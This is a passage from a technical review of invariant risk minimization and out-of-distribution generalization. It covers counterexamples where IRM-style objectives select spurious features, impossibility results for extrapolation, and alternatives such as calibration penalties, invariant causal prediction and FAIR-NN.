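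Even the corrected condition requires more distance than is necessary for the construction. A new example lies about √d_e from its own mean, in a direction nearly perpendicular to the line between the new mean and a training mean. If those means are D apart, the example's squared distance from the training mean is about D² + d_e. For ε = 2, the example therefore usually falls outside the ball once D is well above √d_e, which is 10 here.

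Rosenfeld and colleagues estimate how often such distances arise by assuming that the environmental means are drawn from a normal distribution. If each coordinate of the mean has standard deviation s across environments, two means lie about s·√(2d_e) apart. With ε = 2, a new mean falls outside the balls when s is more than about 0.7 times the standard deviation within an environment.

### Which reversals cause failure

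Suppose the new environment in the example has mean (−3, …, −3). Its distance from (−1, …, −1) is 20, which meets the condition for δ = 0.5. ERM's weights are close to 2 on every feature, so its output for examples labeled +1 averages about 2 − 600 = −598, with a standard deviation of 20. The constructed predictor gets almost every example wrong, while the optimal invariant predictor is still 84% accurate.

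Exactly reversing a training environment does no such harm. If the new mean is (−1, …, −1), its examples land in the balls that already surround the training examples with the opposite label. The constructed predictor ignores z_e there and scores 84%, while ERM scores close to zero. For IRM to fail in this construction, the reversed environment must also put its examples where the training data had none, so the theorem does not show that IRM fails whenever correlations reverse.

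### Why the training constraints leave room

Both the risk and the invariance penalty are averages over the training distribution, so changing Φ where that distribution puts no probability changes neither. A linear Φ can't be changed only in that region, because its values on d linearly independent inputs determine its values everywhere. A flexible Φ can satisfy the training constraints near the data and take any values elsewhere, and each additional environment would only add two balls in which Φ is constrained.

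The same reasoning gives a more negative result when the relevant variables are measured. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) studies a label equal to an unknown function of the inputs X plus noise, where hidden variables may affect both X and the noise. The goal is to minimize the worst-case squared error over future environments, which arise from interventions on X. Christiansen and colleagues define generalization as possible if a single predictor's worst-case error is close to the best achievable under every model that fits the training distribution.

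Their Proposition 4.7 covers the case where the unknown function may be any continuous function and the interventions move X into a region outside its training support. For every predictor and every number c, some model produces the same training distribution but gives the predictor a worst-case error at least c above the best possible. This is because changing the true function only outside the support leaves the training distribution the same, and the change can be arbitrarily large. The result holds even if the data determine the function perfectly inside the support.

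Restricting the label function is not always enough for out-of-distribution generalization. In Proposition 4.9, the label depends linearly on X, but X depends on an outside variable A through an unknown continuous function. If an intervention sets A to values absent from training, and hidden variables affect both X and the label, then every predictor other than the true linear function can do arbitrarily badly. A can also simply identify the environment, in which case an unseen environment may move X outside its training support. Proposition 4.2 shows that even a fully linear model fails if interventions can change how the hidden variables act on X in ways that the training data do not reveal.

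The two papers describe different problems. In the setting of Proposition 4.7, no predictor is safe, because the relation between input and label is unknown in the new region. In the latent Gaussian model, the optimal invariant predictor is safe because it uses only the invariant features, which have the same distribution everywhere, but the training objective barely distinguishes it from a predictor that fails. Knowing how the label behaves outside the training support would solve the first problem but not the second, which requires some restriction on Φ or some reason for training to lead to the right solution.

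*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) distinguishes the problem of extrapolation from the "no free lunch" theorem, under which all learning algorithms perform equally well on unseen inputs when every labelling is equally likely. That theorem no longer applies if the world is assumed to be regular, for example smooth or sparse. Extrapolation can still fail, because two smooth, sparse processes can be practically alike on the training range and diverge beyond it. Cross-validation inside that range does little to distinguish them, but extending the range far enough does. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves a version of this result for binary labels on a countable set of inputs. A training distribution can have infinitely many inputs in its support and still leave out the ones that matter, so for every learner and every sample size there is a labelling on which the learner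 fails.

### Restrictions that allow extrapolation

Christiansen and colleagues also give sufficient conditions for avoiding their impossibility result. If the data determine the function on the support, and any two functions in the allowed class that agree there agree everywhere, then generalization is possible for a broad set of interventions on X, however far they move the data. The second condition holds for weighted sums of a fixed list of functions that are linearly independent on the support, and for differentiable functions that extend linearly outside it. Linear models are a special case, which is why the linear theorems in invariance-based learning can extrapolate.

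A limit on steepness gives a weaker guarantee. If no function in the class has a slope above K, two functions that agree on the support can differ by at most 2Kh at a distance h from it. Christiansen and colleagues prove that the excess worst-case error is then at most 4K²h² for interventions that cut the link between X and the hidden variables. With K = 1, the bound is 0.04 at a distance of 0.1 and 16 at a distance of 2. The limit therefore protects a predictor close to the training data but guarantees little far from it.

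Stronger smoothness assumptions allow extrapolation further beyond the training data. *Into the danger zone* (2026) studies holomorphic functions, which have a convergent power series around every point, so their values in a small region determine them everywhere. For training data spread uniformly over a box, the paper derives how fast the error on larger boxes shrinks as the training set grows. The estimators require a rough estimate of how far the test data will extend.

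Ordinary neural networks satisfy no restriction this strong, since a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. The Φ in the counterexample jumps at the edge of each ball, which a network cannot do exactly, but a continuous version that brings in z_e gradually outside the balls would work equally well. In their talk, Rosenfeld and colleagues listed as an open question whether limiting the complexity of Φ could help invariance objectives outperform ERM in the nonlinear case.

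### How far the counterexample reaches

Theorem 6.1 shows that there is a bad predictor that scores almost as well as the optimal invariant one, and sometimes better. If z_e improves predictions outside the balls, the bad predictor lowers the training risk by an amount proportional to p, while its penalty is proportional to λp². For any fixed λ, the reduction in risk therefore exceeds the penalty once d_e is large enough. In the numerical example, λ would have to exceed about 35,000 times the average reduction in loss per example outside the balls to guarantee that the optimal invariant predictor scores better.

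But a low objective value does not mean that gradient descent ends up at this solution. Only examples outside the balls reward the use of z_e there, and their rarity makes this outcome less likely. If a training set contains none, the objective neither favors nor penalizes ERM's weights in that region, and what the network does there depends on its architecture and on how training proceeds.

The theorem also concerns IRM's penalized objective, not its exact constraint. Rosenfeld and colleagues used the penalized objective because nonlinear features make the best linear classifier hard to characterize. With unlimited data, the exact constraint would generally reject their representation, because the Gaussian environments overlap everywhere and, outside the balls, the expected label given z_c and z_e differs between environments. Any tolerance for small violations would allow the representation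 again. Such tolerance also allows cruder errors. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) argues that if the training environments are very similar and environmental features already give a low loss, the gradient penalty can stay small in training and become large at test.

When E ≤ d_e, the exact constraint does not stop a nonlinear Φ from using the environmental features. In the linear theorem, these features have the same relation to the label in every training environment along a misleading direction. A nonlinear Φ can still use that direction by undoing f and then applying the same matrix. This representation satisfies the constraint exactly and has a lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor. Theorem 6.1 therefore adds most when there are more environments than environmental features, where a linear Φ would have succeeded.

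*Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Toyota and Fukumizu, 2023) gives a positive result for the exact IRM problem, but it assumes much of what is in doubt. In its setting, Φ and the classifier can be any continuous functions, and the label has a fixed relation to some coordinates of the input. For squared loss, Toyota and Fukumizu proved that IRM's solution minimizes the OOD risk under four conditions. Three are fairly mild: the training environments jointly cover all values of the invariant coordinates, the label's distribution varies continuously with those coordinates, and Φ has more output dimensions than there are invariant coordinates. The fourth is that every representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all possible ones. They note that nobody has found sufficient conditions for this in their setting, so there is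 still no nonlinear version of general position.

The counterexample also requires the new environment's examples to fall where training examples almost never do, so the theorem covers only shifts that bring new values of the environmental features, not new combinations of familiar values. The training environments may still overlap completely with each other, and they nearly do in the numerical example.

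That limit matters for Rosenfeld and colleagues' broader conclusion that invariance objectives can succeed only if the training environments approximately cover the space of possible ones, and that ERM would then do just as well. This is plausible if "cover" means that the training data already included environments like the new one, but it does not follow if the training data merely contain all the feature values. In Colored MNIST, both colours occur in both training environments, so there is no empty region in which Φ could switch behaviour. But the test environment, where colour points to the wrong label 90% of the time, resembles neither of them, and ERM fails there while a predictor based on shape does not.

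Within its limits, the counterexample is not specific to IRM's penalty. Only the bound on the penalty depends on the objective, so the other three claims hold for any other invariance penalty. Rosenfeld and colleagues work out the bound for one alternative, a penalty on the variance of the risks across environments. The constructed predictor differs from the optimal invariant one on at most a fraction p of the data in each environment, so its error rates lie within an interval of length p. Their variance is therefore at most p²/4, which is below 4 × 10⁻¹² in the numerical example. Rosenfeld and colleagues state that the same argument gives similar results for the remaining objectives, but they do not carry it out.

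Some researchers instead penalize the square root of the variance, for which the corresponding bound is p/2. The penalty could then be of the same order as the reduction in risk, so the argument no longer shows that the bad predictor has a lower objective than the good one at a fixed λ in high dimensions. The two predictors would still be nearly indistinguishable on any realistic sample.

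## How a linear last layer can certify the wrong features

The counterexample of Rosenfeld and colleagues needs many environmental features and a new environment far from the training data. Kamath and colleagues found a failure that needs neither. Their input is only two bits, every combination of bits occurs in every environment, and the learner has unlimited data. The failure comes from the last layer, because IRM's definition compares the classifier with all possible functions, while IRMv1 only checks whether rescaling the output would reduce the loss.

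Arjovsky and colleagues noticed part of this problem in 2019. A representation that sends every input to zero passes any linear test, because zero times any number is still zero, but a constant prediction would do better if the average label is not zero. They expected the risk term to remove such cases, because minimizing it would push Φ towards a form for which no classifier beats the linear one. They left open whether other non-invariant predictors could score well on both the risk term and the invariance penalty.

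### Two tests of invariance

A predictor passes the full test if it has the form w∘Φ and, in every training environment, no function of Φ predicts better than w. It passes the scalar test if, in every training environment, multiplying its output by a constant cannot lower its risk. Rescaling w gives another function of Φ, so every predictor that passes the full test also passes the scalar test, but a predictor can pass the scalar test and fail the full one.

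Widening the linear layer does not make the test stricter. Kamath and colleagues proved that a predictor passes the scalar test exactly when it passes the test with a linear layer of any width. This holds because Φ can place its single output along one direction of a larger space, where a linear layer can only rescale it.

The tests can be compared on a two-bit version of Colored MNIST. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The shape X₁ differs from the label with probability α in every environment, and the colour X₂ with probability β_e, which varies between environments. The original Colored MNIST has α = 0.25.

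For the full test, Kamath and colleagues computed the expected label on each of the 15 non-empty subsets of the four possible inputs. The expected label is the same in every environment for only five subsets. Two of these consist of all inputs with a given shape. The other three are the inputs whose bits match, the inputs whose bits differ, and all four inputs, and on each of them the expected label is zero. So under squared loss, the only predictors that pass the full test are the constant 0 and (1 − 2α) times the shape.

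### The two-bit failure

The failure appears with label noise α = 0.1 and training environments with colour noise 0.2 and 0.25. In the test environment the colour noise is 0.9, which reverses the correlation between colour and label. The table gives each method's predictor and its squared loss, ½(prediction − label)². Flipping both bits flips the sign of the prediction, so two output values are enough to describe each predictor.

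| Predictor | Output, both bits +1 | Output, shape +1 and colour −1 | Loss, β = 0.2 | Loss, β = 0.25 | Loss, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full test | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, scalar test | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

These are the published losses. The ERM predictor's loss in the reversed environment is 0.30, not 0.28, but the order stays the same. IRM with the full test fits the training data slightly less well, and its loss does not rise when the colour reverses. IRM with the scalar test does worse than ERM, although it was meant to ignore the colour.

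The three trained predictors all take their sign from the shape, so each classifies 90% of examples correctly in every environment. The problem is their confidence, which affects squared or logistic loss but not classification accuracy.

### Where the extra solutions come from

Under squared loss, the scalar test requires the IRMv1 gradient to be zero in each training environment:

𝔼[(Φ(X) − Y)·Φ(X)] = 0.

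The best predictors here are odd, meaning that flipping both bits flips the sign, and every odd function of two bits is a weighted sum Φ = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂. Write a = 1 − 2α for the correlation of shape with label and b_e = 1 − 2β_e for that of colour. The condition then becomes

w₁² + w₂² + 2ab_e·w₁w₂ = a·w₁ + b_e·w₂.

Each environment's equation describes an ellipse in the plane of the two weights, w₁ and w₂. Subtracting the equations for two environments with different b_e leaves 2a·w₁w₂ = w₂, so either w₂ = 0 or 2a·w₁ = 1.

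- If w₂ = 0, the equation gives w₁ = 0 or w₁ = a. These are the two predictors that pass the full test.
- If w₂ ≠ 0, then w₁ = 1/(2a), and substituting this back gives w₂ = ±√(½ − 1/(4a²)). Both of these predictors use the colour.

With α = 0.1, a is 0.8, so the extra solutions have w₁ = 0.625 and w₂ = ±0.331. The positive w₂ gives the outputs 0.96 and 0.29 in the table. Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, supplied this closed form after Kamath and colleagues found the solutions numerically.

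The extra solutions exist only if a² > ½, that is, when α is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. The problem therefore did not appear in the original Colored MNIST, where α = 0.25. The scalar test fails when the invariant feature is strong, which is when it would be most useful. The same failure occurs with logistic loss, but over a narrower range, when α is below about 0.077.

The false solution passes the scalar condition because that condition only requires the errors to sum to zero after each is weighted by the output and by how often it occurs. Errors at different output values can therefore cancel. In the environment with colour noise 0.2, the solution outputs 0.956 when both bits are +1, slightly above the average label of 0.946. When the shape is +1 and the colour is −1, it outputs 0.294, below the average label of 0.385. The weighted errors sum to zero. They also sum to zero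 in the reversed environment, where both outputs are badly wrong because the average labels are 0 and 0.976.

### Why more environments do not help

The false solution passes the scalar test in the reversed environment because the gradient is a straight-line function of the colour noise. For any Φ it equals F(Φ) + β_e·G(Φ), where F and G do not depend on the environment. If it is zero at two different values of β_e, then F and G are both zero, and so is the gradient at every other value. Two environments therefore determine everything that the scalar test can ever reveal about this family, and infinitely many would leave the same four odd solutions. (Two environments also suffice for the full test, and Kamath and colleagues extend that result to other families that vary smoothly enough.)

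Adding environments can change only which of the four solutions has the lowest average risk. The false solution with positive colour weight has the lowest when the average colour noise is below about 0.29, and its mirror image does above about 0.71. IRM with the scalar test selects the shape predictor only between those values, where colour is a weak signal on average.

The linear theorem from 2019 does not rule out the false solution either. Kamath and colleagues point out that the theorem does not cover the two-bit problem, because it assumes independent additive noise and the two-bit problem flips signs instead. The theorem's general position condition also fails. If u is the difference between the false solution and the shape predictor, the vectors q_e for all two-bit environments lie on one line through the origin, so a representation of rank 1 can send them all to zero, however many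 there are.

Tuning the penalty strength λ cannot fix IRMv1 here either. The false solution has zero penalty and a lower training risk than the shape predictor, so it has the lower objective at every λ. Kamath and colleagues found that the minimizer moves smoothly from the ERM predictor to the false solution as λ grows. The weight on the colour rises from 0.25 to 0.33, so in this example a stronger invariance penalty makes the model rely more on the environmental feature.

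Finite data cause a separate problem. With α = 0.25 and three environments, the exact constraint works. But when Kamath and colleagues shifted the noise rates by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling error, only the constant 0 satisfied the scalar constraint, because the three ellipses no longer met at any other point. IRMv1 still works with such errors while λ is small, but its solution jumps to the constant 0 as λ increases.

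### The same failure in a trained network

Kamath and colleagues then trained networks on coloured digits, where the model has to extract shape and colour from pixels. They used the small fully connected network from the 2019 paper (one hidden layer according to the main text, two according to the appendix) with squared loss, and ran each method 100 times with random hyperparameters and data splits. Arjovsky and colleagues had picked the IRMv1 settings that did best on the test environment, which favoured IRMv1, so Kamath and colleagues compared the whole distribution of results instead.

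On the original problem, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, though it did not quite match the optimal invariant predictor. On the altered problem, with α = 0.1 and colour noise 0.2 and 0.25, their test losses were about the same. The replication therefore confirms that IRMv1 loses its advantage, but not the two-bit calculation's prediction that it does worse than ERM. The results came closer to that prediction when Kamath and colleagues gave the network separate branches for shape and colour, most clearly when they also made colour the invariant feature. The effect was generally weaker with logistic loss.

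Choosing a model was hard even where IRMv1 worked. On the original problem, the run with the best training objective did notably worse at test time than a model that always predicts 0.

Test accuracies in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) show the same pattern. ERM reached 17% and IRMv1 67% on the original problem, compared with 73% and 77% on the altered one. The ideal ERM predictor would reach 90% on the altered problem, so these networks used colour more than the calculation suggests, probably because digits are harder to learn than colours.

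### Two invariant predictors, one wrong choice

Kamath and colleagues found a second flaw, which affects even the full test. Several predictors may be truly invariant, and the one with the lowest training risk may not have the lowest OOD risk.

The example has two features, X₁ and X₂, each taking the values −1, 0 and +1. X₁ takes each value with probability ⅓. X₂ is 0 with probability ⅓ + 2θ_e and otherwise equally likely to be −1 or +1, where θ_e varies between −1/6 and ⅓ across environments. In every environment, the expected label is 0.3·X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.3·X₂ given X₂ alone. Given both, it depends on θ_e, so for almost every choice of two or more training environments, an invariant predictor can use at most one of the features. The best one that uses X₁ is 0.3·X₁ and the best one that uses X₂ is 0.3·X₂, so IRM picks one of these.

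The squared loss of 0.3·X₁ is 0.47 in every environment. The squared loss of 0.3·X₂ is 0.47 + 0.09·θ_e, because X₂ carries no information when it is 0. If θ_e = −0.1 in all the training environments, for example, X₂ is 0 only 13% of the time and 0.3·X₂ has a loss of 0.461, so IRM selects it. But as θ_e approaches ⅓, X₂ is almost always 0 and the loss approaches 0.50, the same as always predicting 0. 0.3·X₁ therefore has the lower OOD risk, but nothing in IRM's objective favours it.

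The example also fits poorly with the idea of an optimal invariant predictor that uses all the invariant features, because each feature is invariant alone but the pair is not. Kamath and colleagues note that requiring the joint distribution of label and representation to stay the same would select X₁. That requirement is too strict in general, because no representation can meet it if the label proportions change between environments.

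### Replies that add or replace a condition

One repair keeps the scalar test and also requires equal risk in all training environments. Chen, Zhou and colleagues proved that, in the two-bit family, this combination leaves exactly the predictors that pass the full test, for every α. In the calculation above, the false solution has a loss of 0.25 − 0.165·b_e, which changes with the colour noise, so the added requirement rules it out. The shape predictor meets the requirement because its loss is 0.18 in every environment.

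Requiring equal risk would also select 0.3·X₁ over 0.3·X₂, because only 0.3·X₁ has the same loss in every environment. But this assumes that the label is equally hard to predict in every environment. If one hospital records diagnoses more carelessly than another, the correct predictor has unequal risks and the requirement excludes it.

On the altered Colored MNIST, a penalty on the variance of the risks reached 83% test accuracy by itself. Adding the IRMv1 penalty with fixed penalty weights gave 82%, and an optimizer that adjusts those weights during training gave 84%. Networks trained without misleading colours reached 87%. Most of the improvement over IRMv1's 77% therefore came from the variance penalty.

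Huh and Baidya, in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), replace the condition because, they argue, IRM compares environments only indirectly. The full test makes the expected label equal a fixed function of the output in each environment, and the environments agree only because they share that function. With a scalar test under squared loss, the condition becomes 𝔼[Φ(X)·Y] = 𝔼[Φ(X)²]. Both sides can vary between environments, so meeting the condition in each one no longer ensures that the environments agree.

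Their alternative reverses the roles of label and output. It requires 𝔼[Φ(X) | Y], the average output for each label, to be the same in every environment. The practical version needs only 𝔼[Φ(X)·Y] to be the same. In the two-bit problem this reads

a·w₁ + b₁·w₂ = a·w₁ + b₂·w₂,

which forces w₂ = 0 at once. The condition is linear in the weights, so there are no extra solutions, and minimizing the risk then gives the shape predictor. Huh and Baidya proved that with linear mixing and a linear predictor, more than d_e training environments in general position remove all the environmental features. Unlike Rosenfeld and colleagues, they did not need to assume Gaussian features.

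Unlike IRM, the condition assumes that the label proportions and the distribution of the invariant features stay the same across environments. Like the matching algorithms for linear data, it would discard a cause whose variance differs between environments. Huh and Baidya also give no theorem for nonlinear representations. The practical version provides only E − 1 equations for E environments, and a network can satisfy them in many ways.

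The network experiments used a Colored MNIST with α = 0.1 and colour noise of 0 and 0.2. With an optimization technique that enforces constraints without a huge penalty, the new condition reached 90% test accuracy and IRMv1 reached 91%, compared with 80% for ERM. But the test risk was 0.29 for the new condition and 0.47 for IRMv1, where the best achievable was 0.24. The difference doesn't show up in accuracy because two linear predictors make the same decisions whenever both give shape more weight than colour. With the usual penalty, IRMv1 often collapsed to the constant 0, and its accuracy was 52%.

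### Testing with richer classifiers

The more direct reply is to make the practical test resemble the full one. The obstacle in Arjovsky's thesis was that the gradient penalty loses its meaning for nonlinear classifiers. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, avoid training such a classifier. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often events happen, so that events given a probability of 0.9 happen 90% of the time. They proved that a model calibrated in every training environment passes the full test, and that any binary predictor that passes the test becomes calibrated in all of those environments after one fixed transformation of its output.

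Their penalty multiplies the errors of each pair of examples and gives the product more weight when the two outputs are similar, so an overestimate at 0.96 can no longer cancel an underestimate at 0.29. On the two-bit problem, only the shape predictor and the constant predictor make this penalty zero in both environments. Across models trained on Colored MNIST with several methods, the calibration error also predicted test accuracy better than the IRMv1 penalty did, with a correlation of −0.92 compared with −0.59. Both the error and the IRMv1 penalty were measured on held-out data from the training environments, so a practitioner could compute them.

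In the two-bit problem, one more test function would be enough. An odd predictor has only two output magnitudes, so if it satisfies both the scalar condition and 𝔼[(Φ(X) − Y)·Φ(X)³] = 0, errors at one magnitude cannot cancel errors at the other. A network has a continuous range of outputs, and the supplement to *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* shows that no finite list of such functions gives an exact relation between environments. A longer list can still shrink the set of false solutions, but it gives no general guarantee.

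Other methods do not use a learned classifier. *Learning Invariant Representations with a Nonparametric Nadaraya-Watson Head* (2023) replaces the last layer with a fixed rule that predicts from the labels of similar reference examples. Training adjusts only Φ, and the choice of reference examples enforces the invariance. The method did better than IRM on every data set in the comparison, even when the researchers froze Φ and trained an ordinary linear classifier on it. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) gives a kernel-based criterion that holds exactly when the label is independent of the environment given the chosen inputs. However, it selects among measured variables and does not learn a representation.

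Richer tests do not answer the objection of Rosenfeld and colleagues. With too few environments, a model that uses a misleading direction can be calibrated in all of them and still fail in a new one. Wald and colleagues proved that calibration excludes environmental features, but their proof covers only linear models with Gaussian features and more than 2d_e environments. They present it as motivation for their method rather than a full justification.

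### Agreement about something other than the label

Both tests so far measure how well the output predicts the label. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when environments share an optimum of maximal coding rate reduction, an objective based on the geometry of the representation. The coding rate is roughly the number of bits needed to describe a set of feature vectors to a given precision. The objective is the rate for all the data minus the average rate within each class. It is high when each class is compact and the classes lie in different directions.

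Zhou and colleagues apply IRM's principle to this objective by requiring that a single linear transformation of the representation be optimal in every training environment. Their data again consist of two bits. One always equals the label, and the other disagrees with it at a rate δ_e that varies by environment. They then examine a representation that keeps only the second, environmental bit and maps its two values to perpendicular unit vectors.

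Their Theorem 4.1 states that this representation satisfies the requirement exactly, for any set of disagreement rates. For every δ_e, the optimal transformations are those that keep the two vectors perpendicular and of unit length, except that at δ_e = ½ every permitted transformation is optimal. The objective does not depend on which vector belongs to which class, so it has the same value at δ_e and at 1 − δ_e. If the bit matches the label 99% of the time in training and 1% of the time at test, the same transformation remains optimal and the objective is unchanged, but the classifier's error rises from 1% to 99%.

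The representation that keeps the stable bit scores strictly higher than the environmental one whenever δ_e is above zero in training, and Zhou and colleagues proved that every exact optimum of the unconstrained objective in this model has zero test error. But as the training disagreement rates shrink, the environmental representation comes arbitrarily close to the constrained optimum, while its error after a reversal approaches 100%. All four inputs still occur in training, so missing support is not the cause. The result does not establish whether gradient descent would reach such a solution. Zhou and colleagues ran only one experiment with a trained network, on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. They used the objective without the invariance requirement, and accuracy on waterbirds against land was 11%.

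They also show that the error of any fixed classifier changes little between two environments if the classes keep their proportions and the distribution of the representation within each class changes little. Huh and Baidya's condition enforces part of this requirement, since it holds the average output for each label constant. It would reject the environmental bit whenever two training environments had different disagreement rates.

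## Guarantees for nonlinear models when the relevant variables are measured

The failures described so far arise because a flexible representation can transform the input in countless ways. Fewer failures are possible when the input is already a list of meaningful variables, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and test results. The learner then only has to choose which variables to use, and the number of choices is finite. Some guarantees still hold in this case, even if the relation between the chosen variables and the label is nonlinear and a neural network estimates it.

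### Testing subsets with nonlinear models

Peters and colleagues also stated a nonlinear version of invariant causal prediction: a subset of variables is invariant if the label has the same distribution given those variables in every environment, at all values that the environments share. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, turned this into a working method. For every subset S of the variables, it tests the hypothesis

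Y is independent of the environment, given X_S.

Like the linear method, the nonlinear method returns the variables common to all subsets that the test does not reject. The set of direct causes satisfies the hypothesis if no environment acts directly on the label and no hidden variable affects both the label and the inputs. The linear method's guarantee against false selections then carries over, as long as the test controls its error rate.

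A linear test on nonlinear data does lose the guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, the environment shifts X₁, and

Y = X₁ + 0.5X₁² + noise,
X₂ = 0.5X₁² − X₁ + Y + noise.

Here X₁ is a cause of the label and X₂ is an effect. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that X₂ equals X₁² plus noise, so X₂ can stand in for the squared term that a linear function of X₁ misses. The regression Y = X₁ + 0.5X₂ fits equally well in every environment, while a linear regression on X₁ alone does not. With unlimited data, the linear method therefore wrongly identifies X₂ as a cause. A nonlinear test also accepts X₁ alone, so the intersection of the accepted sets is {X₁}, which is correct.

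This hypothesis is hard to test because no test can control its error rate for every possible distribution and still detect anything. Each practical test therefore assumes that the label depends on the variables in some fairly simple way. Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared six kinds of test in simulations. One that did well throughout fits a single nonlinear model to the pooled data and checks whether its residuals have the same distribution in each environment. All six kept the rate of false selections near or below the intended 5%. But that rate understates the tests' errors, because a method that wrongly rejects the true set often returns nothing, which does not count as a false selection. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* measured the tests' error rates directly for a kernel-based version. Two natural designs rejected truly invariant sets 49% and 100% of the time when the intended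 rate was 5%, and the best design still rejected too often.

Because the method is cautious, it selects too few variables. Heinze-Deml and colleagues applied it to United Nations data on fertility rates, with nine candidate variables and continents as environments. The test accepted three subsets that had no variable in common, so the method returned the empty set. This happened largely because infant and under-five mortality are so closely correlated that either can replace the other. To recover some information, the researchers also report "defining sets", each of which contains at least one direct cause with high probability. Infant and under-five mortality together form such a set.

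The accepted models were still useful for prediction. Heinze-Deml and colleagues left out each continent in turn and predicted the change in fertility in its countries. The accepted models' intervals, designed to cover 90% of cases, covered 95%, while intervals from a random forest that used all nine variables covered 71%.

In their simulations, power fell quickly as the number of causes grew. Each result's score, from 0 to 1, measures the overlap between the selected and the true variables. The score averaged about a third for a label with one cause and about a tenth for a label with three. For one label, raising the sample size from 2,000 to 5,000 made the result worse, because small errors in the fitted regression became statistically significant and the test rejected the true set of variables.

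### The smallest invariant set and the largest

Some of this caution would be needed even with a perfect test, because invariance alone does not single out the direct causes of the label. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* proves that, under two conditions, a set of variables is invariant exactly when it contains every direct cause and none of the label's direct or indirect effects. The direct causes are therefore the smallest invariant set, but adding an irrelevant variable to them gives another invariant set.

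The two conditions are requirements on the environments. Excluding sets that contain an effect of the label requires some environment to disturb the path from the label to that effect. Excluding sets that miss a cause requires the environments to shift that cause in a way that affects the label. Either condition can hold without the other. If the environments disturb only the effects, for example, the label has the same distribution in all of them. The empty set is then invariant, and a method that intersects the accepted sets returns the empty set however much data it has.

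*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) computes a probability for each candidate set instead of taking the intersection. Several sets can remain plausible when there are few environments, but for prediction the natural choice is the invariant set that predicts the label best. This choice doesn't require the environments to shift the causes.

### FAIR-NN: a second network as the test

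Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, an earlier paper than their NP-hardness result, built a neural method on this idea. They assume that in every environment

Y = m*(X_S*) + ε, with 𝔼[ε | X_S*] = 0.

Here S* is an unknown subset of the measured variables, and m* is an unknown function that is the same in every environment. The noise ε may have a different distribution in each environment, which the residual tests above do not allow. It may also be correlated with variables outside S*, so ordinary regression on all the variables fails.

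The method is called FAIR-NN (for focused adversarial invariance regularization with neural networks). One network, g, predicts the label. For each environment a further network, f_e, looks for a pattern in g's errors there. The objective is

min over g, max over all f_e: Σ_e 𝔼_e[½(Y − g(X))²] + γ Σ_e 𝔼_e[(Y − g(X))·f_e(X) − ½f_e(X)²],

where 𝔼_e is the average in environment e, γ is the penalty strength, and f_e may use only the variables that g uses.

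If g uses the variables S, the best f_e is 𝔼_e[Y | X_S] − g(X), and the second sum becomes

(γ/2) Σ_e 𝔼_e[(g(X) − 𝔼_e[Y | X_S])²].

This is zero only if g gives the expected label for its own variables in every environment. FAIR-NN therefore applies the full test of invariance that IRMv1's scalar test only approximates. The restriction on f_e is essential because, if f_e could use every variable, it would penalize a predictor based on shape for ignoring colour. Gu and colleagues note that the method would then reduce to ordinary least squares.

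The two-bit problem on which IRMv1 fails shows how the penalty works. The expected label given shape alone is ±0.8 in both training environments. When the shape is +1 and the colour is −1, the expected label given both bits is 0.385 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. A predictor that uses both bits cannot match both values, so it is penalized.

Once the variables are fixed, the best compromise is exactly the ERM predictor, so γ affects only which variables are chosen. With unlimited data, the solution is ERM when γ is below about 50 and the optimal invariant predictor when γ is above it. This threshold is the squared difference between ERM's predictions and the invariant ones, divided by how much the expected label varies between environments. It depends strongly on how much the environments differ, and would be about 1.1 if colour disagreed with the label 10% of the time in one environment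 and 40% in the other. Gu and colleagues suggest that 36 is large enough to find causes, but it would be too small for the original pair of environments.

### Why two environments can be enough

A variable is harmful if adding it to S* would change the pooled regression. To identify S*, FAIR-NN requires that for every set S containing harmful variables, the expected label given X_S differs between at least two environments, at values of X_S that both can produce. If this fails, some other set is as invariant as S*, and no method that relies on the expected label can tell which set is right without more environments.

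Two environments can satisfy this condition for any number of variables. The linear theorems for IRM need more environments because a learner can adjust the entries of the matrix Φ until a wrong combination of features looks invariant. A subset either includes a variable or leaves it out, with no entries to adjust, so a wrong subset looks invariant only by coincidence.

Such a coincidence occurred in the earlier regression example, where a variable caused by the label had the same best coefficient in both environments, although the label affected it with different strengths. Gu and colleagues use the same model to show what their condition excludes. The coincidence requires the two strengths to multiply to exactly 1, which has probability zero if they come from a continuous distribution. FAIR-NN would miss it because it compares only expected labels, but the prediction errors also differed,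 so a comparison of whole distributions would catch it.

What matters more than the number of environments is which variables they change. Gu and colleagues proved that, in a causal model without hidden variables and apart from degenerate cases, S* consists of three groups:

- the direct causes of the label;
- its direct effects that the interventions leave untouched, meaning that no environment changes the effect itself or any other direct effect that influences it;
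- the other direct causes of those untouched effects.

If a disease changes a blood marker and both training hospitals measure the marker in the same way, FAIR-NN will use it. This helps in new hospitals that also measure it that way, but not in ones that measure it differently. Gu and colleagues therefore call S* the "pragmatic direct causes". They prove that the expected label given X_S* stays the same in any new environment that intervenes only on variables that the training environments also changed. To recover exactly the direct causes, the environments must intervene on every direct effect of the label that isn't also caused by another direct effect. A single extra environment is enough if it changes all of these effects at once.

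### Error rate and training

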